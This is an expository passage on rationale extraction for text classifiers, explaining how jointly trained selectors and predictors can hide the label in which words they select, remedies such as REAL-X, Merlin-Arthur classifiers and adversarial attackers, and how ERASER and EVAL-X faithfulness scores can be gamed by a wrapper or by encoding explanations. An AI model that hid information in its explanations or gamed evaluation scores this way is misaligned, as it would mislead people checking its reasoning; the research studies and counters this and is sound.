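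The length penalty strengthens the incentive to use a code. In the made-up cardboard review, "lovely amber color" had the lowest loss of the four selections, at 0.0725. If the position of a single selected word gives the rating in tenths, the selector can convey a rating of 0.8 by picking the eighth word, "faintly". The prediction is then exact, and the loss consists of 0.01 for the word and 0.04 for the two switches. Training would favour "faintly" because its total loss is only 0.05. This rationale also meets the narrow standard of faithfulness for select-then-predict models, since "faintly" is the only word that the predictor received.

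### How little a code needs

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise the selector more for each additional feature, where a feature may be a word, a pixel or any other part of the input. It proves that if the full input determines the label with certainty and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution of the training objective selects at most one feature per input and encodes the label in that choice.

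In the proof, the selector classifies the input and selects a different position for each label, and the predictor reads the label from the position. Selecting more features would raise the penalty without reducing the error, so a rationale of several words that are evidence for the label can't do better than this code.

A review of 145 words with two possible labels easily has enough features. The assumption that the text determines the label is less realistic, because two people can write much the same review and give different ratings. Jethani and colleagues therefore extend the argument to uncertain labels by using each mask as an index to a list of probabilities. A 145-word review offers 145 ways to select one word and 10,440 ways to select two, which is plenty to encode probabilities such as "70 per cent positive". But the lemma only describes the optimum, and training may never reach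 it. The recurrent selector of Lei and colleagues chose phrases, nearly always from sentences about the right aspect.

L2X, a 2018 method that also trains the selector and predictor together, did learn such a code. Jethani and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With one selected pixel per image, its predictor named the right digit 96.0 per cent of the time, against 97.8 per cent for a model that received the whole image. One pixel records only how dark the image is at one point. When they gave the same pixels to a predictor trained separately from the selector, a test they call EVAL-X, it was right 11.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

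A rationale can contain relevant evidence and still omit a feature that the prediction relies on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood value that rises when the heart is injured, determines which other evidence matters. If it is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector can pick the heart images for one group and the X-ray for the other, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives. The troponin value then never appears in the rationale, although it matters for every patient. In three artificial datasets with a feature that, like troponin, determines which others matter, the jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

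### Signs of a code in text

Yu and colleagues tested the 2016 method for degeneration. They had it classify short passages about a beer's appearance and penalised it for selecting more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to choose colour words. In one favourable passage, it selected only "dark-brown/black color" and left out "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector and predictor could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that read everything.

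The colours suggest a code but don't prove there is one. BeerAdvocate's reviewers may prefer dark beers, which would make "dark-brown" one of the correlated cues already in the data. Yu and colleagues also think that star ratings, which give the selector finer feedback than two labels, make such codes less likely. When their copy of the 2016 model selected 10 per cent of the words, its precision was 90.1 per cent for predicting ratings and 86.1 per cent for choosing between positive and negative.

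Jacovi and Goldberg tested for codes more directly. They took trained select-then-predict models and trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. If the position and number of selected words had nothing to do with the decision, the classifier should do no better than chance. The table gives its accuracy in per cent; a dash means training failed or they report no result.

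| Dataset | Chance | 2016 method | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (newsgroup topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

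The masks alone often revealed the decision, most clearly on IMDB, where the classifier was right 69.1 per cent of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg add that this does not prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing guarantees that it doesn't. The masks could also reveal the decision without any code. If people who like a film tend to give their verdict at the end, a selector that marks verdicts will mark the end of positive reviews more often.

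The results for FRESH partly support this reading. Its selector receives no feedback from the final predictor, so the two can't develop a code together, yet its masks still predicted the decision better than chance on all six datasets. On IMDB, though, the jointly trained model's masks predicted the decision much better than FRESH's, as one would expect if joint training added its own signal. FRESH's predictor can also still use any signal in the masks, even though it is trained separately. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises a similar concern about tests that retrain a model on selected features, because the new model can learn the label from the locations of the missing features.

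Jacovi and Goldberg also predicted the decisions from the length of the rationales and their counts of commas, full stops, brackets, capital letters and a few other symbols. On IMDB, this gave 57.8 per cent accuracy for the 2016 method's rationales, compared with 51.2 per cent for full reviews. The signal is weak, but a selector that chose words only for their meaning would have no obvious reason to make punctuation more informative.

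A "Trojan explanation" is a rationale that conveys the label in a way its reader would not expect. It need not rely on punctuation or the positions of the selected words. A selector could mark praise in positive reviews and arbitrary words in negative ones, so that the absence of praise signals the negative label. The prediction may still be sensible, because the selector could have reached it on good grounds and then passed it on.

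### Predicting from the words left over

In Yu and colleagues' toy case, all the real evidence stays outside the rationale. They therefore add a third component, a second predictor that receives only the unselected words and tries to predict the label from them. The selector now has to help one predictor and hinder the other. Let $\mathcal{L}_p$ be the loss of the ordinary predictor and $\mathcal{L}_c$ the loss of the second one. The selector minimises

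$$\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_g \max\{\mathcal{L}_p - \mathcal{L}_c + h,\; 0\} + \text{penalties on length and switches}.$$

The middle term is zero when the second predictor's loss exceeds the first's by at least the margin $h$, and positive otherwise. For example, with a margin of 0.2 and losses of 0.3 and 0.4, the term is 0.1. The selector can reduce it to zero by moving some of the remaining evidence into the rationale.

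This term also discourages pure position codes in another way, because the second predictor receives the text with gaps where the selected words were. If the first word is missing from all negative reviews and the last word from all positive ones, the gaps reveal the label as clearly as the rationale does. The colour code is harder to detect from the gaps, but it leaves phrases such as "thick lacing" in the text.

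Yu and colleagues prove that, if the predictors are flexible enough, a selection that meets all their conditions, including comprehensiveness, is an optimum of this objective. The proof doesn't show that such a selection exists for every text, or that training will find it. They trained the selector with REINFORCE, using the predictors' accuracy as the reward because the losses have no upper limit.

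They tested the third component on the 2016 model and on a version in which a classifier first reads the full text and passes its predicted label to the selector. Passing the label improves accuracy but gives the selector the information that a code would convey. The table shows the results for beer appearance, where precision and recall measure agreement with the human-marked sentences. The model that read everything had an accuracy of 87.59 per cent.

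| Model | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| 2016 model | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| 2016 model with third component | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| The same with third component | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

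The selector that received the label had the best accuracy and, apart from random selection, the worst rationales. Adding the third component raised its precision by 17 points and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. For the 2016 model, the third component hardly changed precision but raised recall by five points, so it helped mostly by adding evidence the selector had missed.

A harder test used only the sentences about appearance, so that finding the right topic was not enough, and limited rationales to about eight words. Including the third component in training lowered the accuracy of a predictor that read the leftover words only from 74.6 to 73.2 per cent for the 2016 model, but from 85.8 to 73.6 per cent for the selector that received the label. A model that read the entire passage scored 87.1 per cent, so without the third component, that selector's eight words had conveyed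 the label while nearly all the evidence remained in the leftover words. Even the improved rationales were not comprehensive, because 73.6 per cent is still far above chance.

Yu and colleagues then asked two people to read reviews with the rationale blanked out. The readers had to guess the label before saying whether the remaining text was enough to go on, a rule meant to stop them from choosing "unknown" to save time. They guessed 63.5 per cent of the labels correctly when the 2016 model's rationales were removed, and found the text insufficient in 43.5 per cent of cases. When the full new model's rationales were removed, they guessed 58.0 per cent correctly and found the text insufficient in 54.0 per cent. The new model therefore left less evidence in the remaining text, though the readers still did somewhat better than chance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the third component,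 since the new selector also received the predicted label.

The gains were smaller on the AskUbuntu questions. With 20 per cent of each question selected, the 2016 model's rationales scored lower on retrieval (43.6) than the leftover words (47.8). Adding the third component raised the rationales' score to 48.6 and lowered the leftover words' score only to 46.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the questions contain too many informative words to fit in a short rationale.

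### A predictor that hasn't learned the code

A code needs a predictor that can read it. Jethani and colleagues therefore keep the predictor from learning anything from the selector's choices. In their method, REAL-X, a coin toss decides for each feature whether the predictor receives it during training. The predictor $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q(y \mid r \odot x)\big],$$

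where $r$ is the random mask. The selector maximises the same predictor's success on the masks $z$ that it chooses, minus a penalty on their length:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\Big[\log q(y \mid z \odot x) - \lambda \sum_i z_i\Big].$$

Under random masks, the first word is present in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the predictor does not learn to associate its selection with either label. If the selector then picks "pours" to signal a negative review, the predictor will respond only to the word itself, not to the fact that it was selected. The selector therefore gets better predictions by picking words that are evidence for the label regardless of how they were selected.

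On MNIST, REAL-X was 93.8 per cent accurate, and a separately trained predictor was 86.7 per cent accurate using the same pixels. To check that these gains came from the random masks rather than other details of training, Jethani and colleagues also built a version of REAL-X with joint training. This version was 92.8 per cent accurate, but the separate predictor was only 56.9 per cent accurate using the pixels this version selected. Its selector chose few or no pixels for some ones and sevens, so an almost empty mask probably served as a signal. In the artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, which the other methods often left out. But it also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7 per cent of its selections in one dataset, compared with 1.3 per cent for the jointly trained version.

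Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

Training the predictor on randomly selected words may work less well for text. If each word of a 145-word review is kept with probability one half, about 72 words remain, and a selection of only 14 would practically never occur in training. The predictor would then have to classify short rationales without having been trained on anything like them. A lower probability would help, but someone would have to choose it to suit the length of the rationales.

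Random masks also can't rule out every kind of code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used explanations designed to encode the label that a model had predicted for a film review. These explanations relied on how strongly individual words are associated with each label, and used nothing from the model except its predicted labels. A predictor trained on random subsets still reached 83.7 per cent accuracy from ten such words. A word like "superb" is evidence of a positive review in any subset, so training on random masks doesn't make the predictor ignore it, even if the selector picked it only after predicting "positive" for other reasons.

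*Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli et al., 2024) offers a definition that should cover such cases. An explanation encodes if the inputs it selects predict the label better than their values alone could. The paper expresses this excess as a conditional dependence. For a rationale, this means that the fact that the selector chose these words still helps to predict the label after the words themselves are known.

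### A selector that tries to mislead

One can also expose a code by letting an opponent use it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a code with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky occur equally often in both, but a selector could show the sea whenever the picture contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. The predictor would soon learn to answer "boat" when shown sea.

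Their model therefore has two selectors. Merlin tries to help the predictor, Arthur, find the right class, and Morgana tries to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them sent a given patch and may answer "Don't know". If he takes sea to mean "boat", Morgana can send him the sea from a picture of an island. Arthur does best to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin must send part of the boat. Chang and colleagues had already trained an opposing selector on text in 2019, but their analysis assumed that features are independent of one another and that a selector chooses them one at a time.

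Wäldchen and colleagues derive a guarantee without those assumptions. It concerns the average precision of Merlin's selections, which has a different meaning here from precision against human marks. Take an input, note what Merlin selects, and collect every input that contains the same feature, whatever a selector would choose there. Precision is the share of these inputs that belong to the same class as the original. For the sea code it is only 0.5, because it depends on the feature's presence and not on its selection. The guarantee is

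$$\mathrm{Precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s / \alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s / (\alpha B)}.$$

Both $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ can be estimated on test data. The first is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selection, and the second is the share for which he gives the wrong class from Morgana's. Each is computed separately for each class, and the higher value is used. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. The number $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's at finding the same persuasive features, and the guarantee is weak if Morgana is weak.

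The remaining number, $\kappa$, depends on how features are spread over the data. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, where $\kappa$ is 6, one class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six fruits. The other class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Each fish occurs once in each class, so no individual fish is evidence for either class. Merlin can still use "any fish" as a signal for the first class, and Morgana can exploit it only in the one picture of the other class that contains fish.

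If both error rates are 5 per cent, the classes are of equal size and $\alpha$ is 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.90 when $\kappa$ is 1, 0.71 when it is 6, and 0.44 when it is 20. The last figure is lower than uninformative features would give. No one can currently check whether $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. It can't exceed the number of possible selections in one input, but that limit is 127 for an unbroken phrase of 19 words in a 145-word review, and vastly larger for arbitrary sets of words. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where a large $\kappa$ exists, Merlin would have difficulty finding the features that exploit it. The theorem also covers only two classes and assumes that every input has a single correct class.

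The fish example also shows a weakness in Yu and colleagues' third component. If the selector sends the fish to the ordinary predictor, the second predictor receives a picture with nothing useful in it, as the objective requires. Only the two crowded pictures contain other information it can use. A large gap between the two predictors therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected features are informative.

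Wäldchen and colleagues tested their model on census records and MNIST digits, not on text. They first removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the census records, because those features correlate with sex in the data and Merlin could have used them without any code. They then trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature per person and penalised the feature "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex whatever its value was. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin sent "sex" despite the same penalty. A heavier penalty prevented this, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent and the classifier no longer discriminated by sex. On pairs of MNIST digits, the guarantee, which they calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$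 are small constants, was always below the measured precision, but it was very loose for small selections.

### Correlations that selection creates

These remedies treat a code as something the selector and predictor develop together. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code may start when the predictor finds patterns in selections that contain no message. They trained a selector only to keep about 10 per cent of the words in beer reviews, with no reward for accurate predictions, so its choices were effectively random. They then trained a predictor on these selections. It classified about 95 per cent of the training reviews correctly by aroma, nearly as many as a predictor trained on full reviews.

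Liu and colleagues tested whether the random words contained enough opinion to determine the label by giving the same selections to the predictor trained on full reviews. It was right only about 58 per cent of the time. They conclude that the other predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label. That predictor also did poorly on reviews it had not trained on.

That last result suggests that much of the 95 per cent was memorisation, which requires no signal from a selector. The 58 per cent is only a rough measure of how much opinion the selections contain, because a predictor trained on full reviews may perform poorly on fragments. Yu and colleagues' predictor for appearance, which was trained on random words, reached 65.7 per cent with a tenth of the text. Even so, the random words clearly held far less evidence than a training accuracy of 95 per cent would suggest.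 The selector learns from the predictor's results on training reviews, so if the predictor succeeds there with meaningless words, training puts little pressure on the selector to choose better ones.

The selector can then turn an accident into a correlation. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and all of them contain a full stop. Early in training, the selector happens to choose the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. For the full stop $T$ and selector $g$,

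$$P(Y = 1 \mid T \text{ in the text}) = 0.5, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid T \text{ selected by } g) = 0.6.$$

The predictor learns that a selected full stop makes "positive" slightly more likely. Selecting the full stop then lowers the loss on a positive review and raises it on a negative one, so the selector moves towards choosing it in 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, which makes the predictor more confident still. Cleaning the data would not help, because full stops and labels are not correlated in the original data. Liu and colleagues show a positive review of a beer's appearance for which the 2016 method selected only a full stop, though they say they picked the example by hand.

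Their remedy adds a second selector, the attacker. It looks for words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label:

$$\min_{\theta_a} \; \ell\big(1 - Y,\; m_p(R_a)\big),$$

where $R_a$ is the attacker's selection, $\theta_a$ its adjustable numbers, $m_p$ the predictor and $\ell$ the usual prediction loss. If the predictor takes a full stop to mean "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. If it relies on praise for the beer's colour, the attacker will often find no such praise in a negative review.

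Training then corrects the predictor by requiring it to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection:

$$\min_{\theta_p} \; \ell\big([0.5,\, 0.5],\; m_p(R_a)\big).$$

The program alternates between training the attacker and training the other two parts, which also keep learning from the true labels. The attacker resembles Morgana, and equal probabilities replace "Don't know".

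One might worry about reviews that contain both praise and criticism. The attacker could find real praise in a negative review, and training would then tell the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate the effect. If the selector finds positive evidence in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and the attacker finds it in a share $P_2$ of an equal number of negative ones, the predictor ends up giving it a probability of

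$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2P_1 + 2P_2}$$

of being positive. As long as the evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is never below 0.75.

The same formula gives the full stop a probability of 0.75 as well, because both selectors can find one in every review. The correction therefore weakens the code without removing it. Praise that occurs in all positive reviews and a fifth of the negative ones would have a probability of 0.92. The selector's loss on a positive review is 0.29 with the full stop and 0.09 with the praise, a difference that should be enough to make it select the praise.

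In the experiments, the attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary 2016 method. After the correction, its success rate was around 50 per cent, no better than random guessing. The rationales also agreed better with human marks. The table gives F1 scores for the 2016 method with recurrent networks, with and without the attacker.

| Share of words | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
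| about 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| about 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| about 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

All nine scores rose. On hotel reviews, the gains ranged from 4.6 points for location to 13.6 for service. The attacker also improved FR, a 2022 method in which the selector and predictor share one encoder to make codes less likely. The gain for FR on hotel location was only 0.2 points. Each figure comes from a single random starting point, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

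The beer test also hardly checks for a code used only in negative reviews. For appearance, 923 of the 936 reviews with human marks are positive. A model that selected real praise in positive reviews and a comma in every negative one would lose hardly any F1, although its rationales for negative reviews would be worthless.

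## How is the quality of a rationale measured?

The F1 scores for the beer reviews compare a model's selection with the words people marked, so they measure plausibility. Faithfulness is measured with other scores, which compare the model's predictions with and without some of the words in the text. Most researchers take both kinds of score from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. The table lists its seven datasets, which all come from earlier work.

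| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length in words | Share marked as evidence | Annotators' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | – |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a film review is positive | 774 | 9.4% | 0.80 |
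| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 17.4% | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 26.6% | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither | 16 | 27.3% | 0.80 |

In three of the datasets, the existing marks did not cover all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark some of the texts completely. This took about five minutes for a film review and 31 for a medical trial. In the film reviews set aside for validation, the original marks covered 7.5 per cent of the words, while the complete marks on a sample covered 19.1 per cent. A model that selected all the evidence and nothing else would therefore have a precision of only about 0.39 against the original marks.

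### Agreement with human marks

Suppose an annotator marks "lovely amber color" in the review "pours a lovely amber color but smells faintly of cardboard". Token F1 compares the individual words the model selects with the words the annotator marked. The other score compares spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. A span the model selects counts as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with a marked span is above 0.5. IOU is the number of words the two spans share, divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. The F1 score is then computed from whole spans.

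| Selection | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Highest IOU | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amber color" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "lovely" and "color" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
| "a lovely amber color but" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 |
| "smells faintly of cardboard" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two selections have the same token F1, but only the unbroken one counts as a match. The two measures also differ for real models. On film reviews, the 2016 method had a token F1 of 0.322 and a span F1 of 0.012, presumably because it picked scattered words out of longer marked passages. When DeYoung and colleagues also trained it on the human marks, the span F1 rose to 0.124 and the token F1 fell to 0.285.

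Neither score is a good guide to how well a model predicts. On MultiRC, training the 2016 method on human marks raised its token F1 from 0 to 0.456, but raised its prediction score only from 0.648 to 0.655.

Agreement with annotators also doesn't show what a model relied on. An accurate rationale for the newsgroup classifier that depended on "Posting" and "Host" would get a token F1 of zero, because no annotator would mark those words as evidence of atheism. The classifier's developers could raise the score by adding a program that highlights religious vocabulary, without changing which words the classifier uses.

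Annotators also disagree about which text belongs in a rationale. Model scores can be compared with the last column of the dataset table, which gives the average F1 of individual annotators against the majority of annotators or the existing marks. On FEVER, the best of DeYoung and colleagues' models reached 0.81, close to the human 0.87, while on BoolQ the best model reached 0.13 and people only 0.62. The human figures are probably somewhat too high, because an annotator's own vote can count towards the majority. The human figure for FEVER also comes from only 24 documents.

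Disagreement is greater where the label is a matter of judgement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of social media posts in which annotators had marked evidence of hate speech or offensive language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Each English post had three annotators, and alpha was 0.49 for the marked words and 0.42 for the labels. Two experts annotated the Portuguese comments, which were about Brazilian politicians, and alpha was 0.62 for the words and 0.75 for the labels.

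One of the English posts insults people who support immigration. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "illegal" and "islamic". The third labelled it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". The reference rationale usually keeps only the words that a majority marked, so "idiot" is left out, although it is the plainest insult in the post. The six words that remain are exactly those marked by one of the first two annotators. A model that marked the same six words would have a token F1 of 1, while a model that marked the third annotator's eight words would have 0.71.

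An alternative is to keep graded marks, so that "illegal" counts two thirds and "idiot" one third. Muscato and colleagues trained a classifier to put its attention on the words that people had marked. They conclude that graded marks generally improve results, but their figures are mixed. Switching from majority marks to graded ones, and changing the training loss at the same time, raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681 on the English posts but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.655 on the Portuguese ones. Each figure comes from a single random seed. The stronger argument for graded marks is that they preserve disagreement, so a later reader can see that somebody thought "idiot" mattered.

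### Deleting words and asking again

To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues run the model three times, on the full text $x$, on the rationale $r$ alone, and on the text without the rationale, $x \setminus r$. Let $j$ be the label that the model predicts for the full text, whether or not it is correct, and let $m(\cdot)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to that label. The scores are

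$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 from the full review, 0.85 from the rationale alone and 0.40 from the remaining words. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when the classifier has only the rationale, $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$, so a high score is good. Either score can be negative. A sufficiency of −0.05 would mean that the classifier gave the label a higher probability from the rationale alone than from the full review.

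The sufficiency score is easy to misread because lower is better, while for comprehensiveness higher is better. A negative correlation between the two therefore means that models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Muscato and colleagues found a strong negative correlation across their models but describe it as a trade-off.

LIME, gradients and attention give every word a score without choosing a rationale, so an evaluator has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to delete or keep. DeYoung and colleagues try the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and average the results. They measure agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the words people marked rank above the rest. The table gives their results for one film-review classifier.

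| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness but hardly better than random scores on agreement with people. Attention had the best agreement but the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. Ranking the methods by agreement alone would give the wrong order for a developer who wants to know what the classifier used.

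The random row is a needed baseline because the scores have no fixed meaning. On BoolQ, where the classifier predicted poorly, randomly chosen words had a sufficiency of 0.005, and words selected by attention had 0.022. Lower is better, so the random words scored better than those selected by attention, probably because the model had learned little from any of the words.

### Text that nobody would write

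Deleting "lovely amber color" from the cardboard review leaves "pours a but smells faintly of cardboard". The classifier was trained on whole reviews, and its training didn't determine how it should respond to such a fragment. When its confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.40, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the remaining text. Sufficiency scores raise the same doubt, since "lovely amber color" alone isn't a review either. This is the out-of-distribution problem, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes it for sufficiency, which researchers also measure for human marks. If a model's confidence drops when its input is only the text a person marked, the cause may be the missing context or the model's poor handling of fragments.

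Deleting random words shows roughly how much deletion alone lowers the model's confidence. If removing "pours", "but" and "of" lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, most of the drop of 0.50 might have nothing to do with the evidence. On film reviews, removing random words lowered confidence by 0.058, so the strangeness of the altered text probably explains only a small part of LIME's drop of 0.187. The control is imperfect because random words include some evidence, and because cutting a whole phrase may disturb a text more or less than cutting scattered words.

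Instead of deleting words, some researchers randomly blank out part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance. *Noiser* (2025) uses scores of this kind by Zhao and Aletras. These scores take the whole ranking of words into account and avoid an arbitrary cut-off. But a partly blanked vector is also unlike anything in ordinary training, and switching from deletion to partial blanking can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Muscato and colleagues tested two families of hate speech classifiers, one trained to match its attention to human marks and the other trained first to predict hidden marks. The attention family had better sufficiency on both datasets when words were deleted, but the other family did when vectors were partly blanked, though only narrowly on the Portuguese comments.

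Other methods change the model's training so that fragments resemble the texts it was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, propose adding randomly masked copies of the texts to the training data. A developer can do this before training a model, but it doesn't help someone examining a finished one, because retraining would produce a different model that might make its predictions for different reasons. ROAR, a 2019 method, retrains the model on texts with their highest-scoring words removed. It has the same drawback, and Jethani and colleagues add that the retrained model can learn any code that the selections contain.

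### A separate judge

EVAL-X, the test that revealed the one-pixel code on handwritten digits, avoids this by using a separate evaluator. Like REAL-X's predictor, the evaluator is trained on random subsets of the words, so it can handle fragments and can't learn a selector's code. EVAL-X then measures how well the evaluator predicts the correct label from the selected words alone.

Jethani and colleagues check whether accuracy falls sharply when the evaluator replaces the model's own predictor. They tested L2X, a jointly trained method, on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor was right 75.0 per cent of the time, while the evaluator, given the same patches, was right 54.0 per cent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The patches therefore contained little that a reader without the code could use.

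But EVAL-X measures something different from the ERASER scores. It doesn't use the model under examination after the rationale is selected, and its evaluator is trained to predict the correct label. If an explanation method highlighted "lovely amber color" for the brewery's classifier, EVAL-X would probably rate the phrase highly as evidence about appearance, even if the classifier had ignored it. The evaluator can also predict poorly from very short rationales, for the same reason as REAL-X's predictor.

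### High scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, asked what would happen if someone tried to maximise these scores. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

A wrapper around an existing classifier can raise its ERASER scores. The wrapper contains a second network, trained to recognise whether an input is a whole text, a rationale for a particular label, or what remains after removing the rationale. The wrapper sends whole texts to the original classifier. It sets the probability of the corresponding label to 1 for a rationale and to 0 for a remainder. If the classifier calls a review positive with a probability of 0.90, the rationale then has a sufficiency of −0.10 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90, the best possible values at that level of confidence.

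The predictions and rationales for real reviews stay the same. The table shows results for film reviews, with the top 10 per cent of words as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses ERASER's sign, so lower values are better. Integrated gradients is a version of the gradient method that adds up derivatives along a path from an empty input to the actual text.

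| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | With wrapper | Sufficiency, original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average and sufficiency improved by 0.05. The classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident from the rationales alone, so sufficiency had little room to improve. It was also 77.7 per cent confident from the remaining words, so comprehensiveness could rise much more. Randomly chosen words had a higher comprehensiveness with the wrapper than any real method had without it. The paper reports identical figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, which looks like a copying error, but the other methods gained just as much on BoolQ. LIME's comprehensiveness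 there, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.73.

On film reviews, the recognising network picked the right category for 85 to 94 per cent of inputs, depending on the source of the rationale. Its ability to do this is further evidence that fragments don't resemble ordinary reviews.

No honest developer would build such a wrapper, but one who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score could arrive at something similar by accident. Two models can agree on every real review, with the same rationales, and still have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89, because the score depends on how a model treats fragments, which ordinary training leaves open. This is less of a problem when comparing explanation methods on a single fixed model, as in the comparison of LIME and attention above, because the model treats fragments the same way for every method.

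The attack on EVAL-X changes the explanations but not the evaluator. One code, mentioned earlier, consists of the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10 per cent below the classifier's 92.5 per cent. With one word from this code, the evaluator's accuracy was only 61.5 per cent, so the code was detected. Once the code had ten words, it was no longer detected, and with fifty the evaluator's accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

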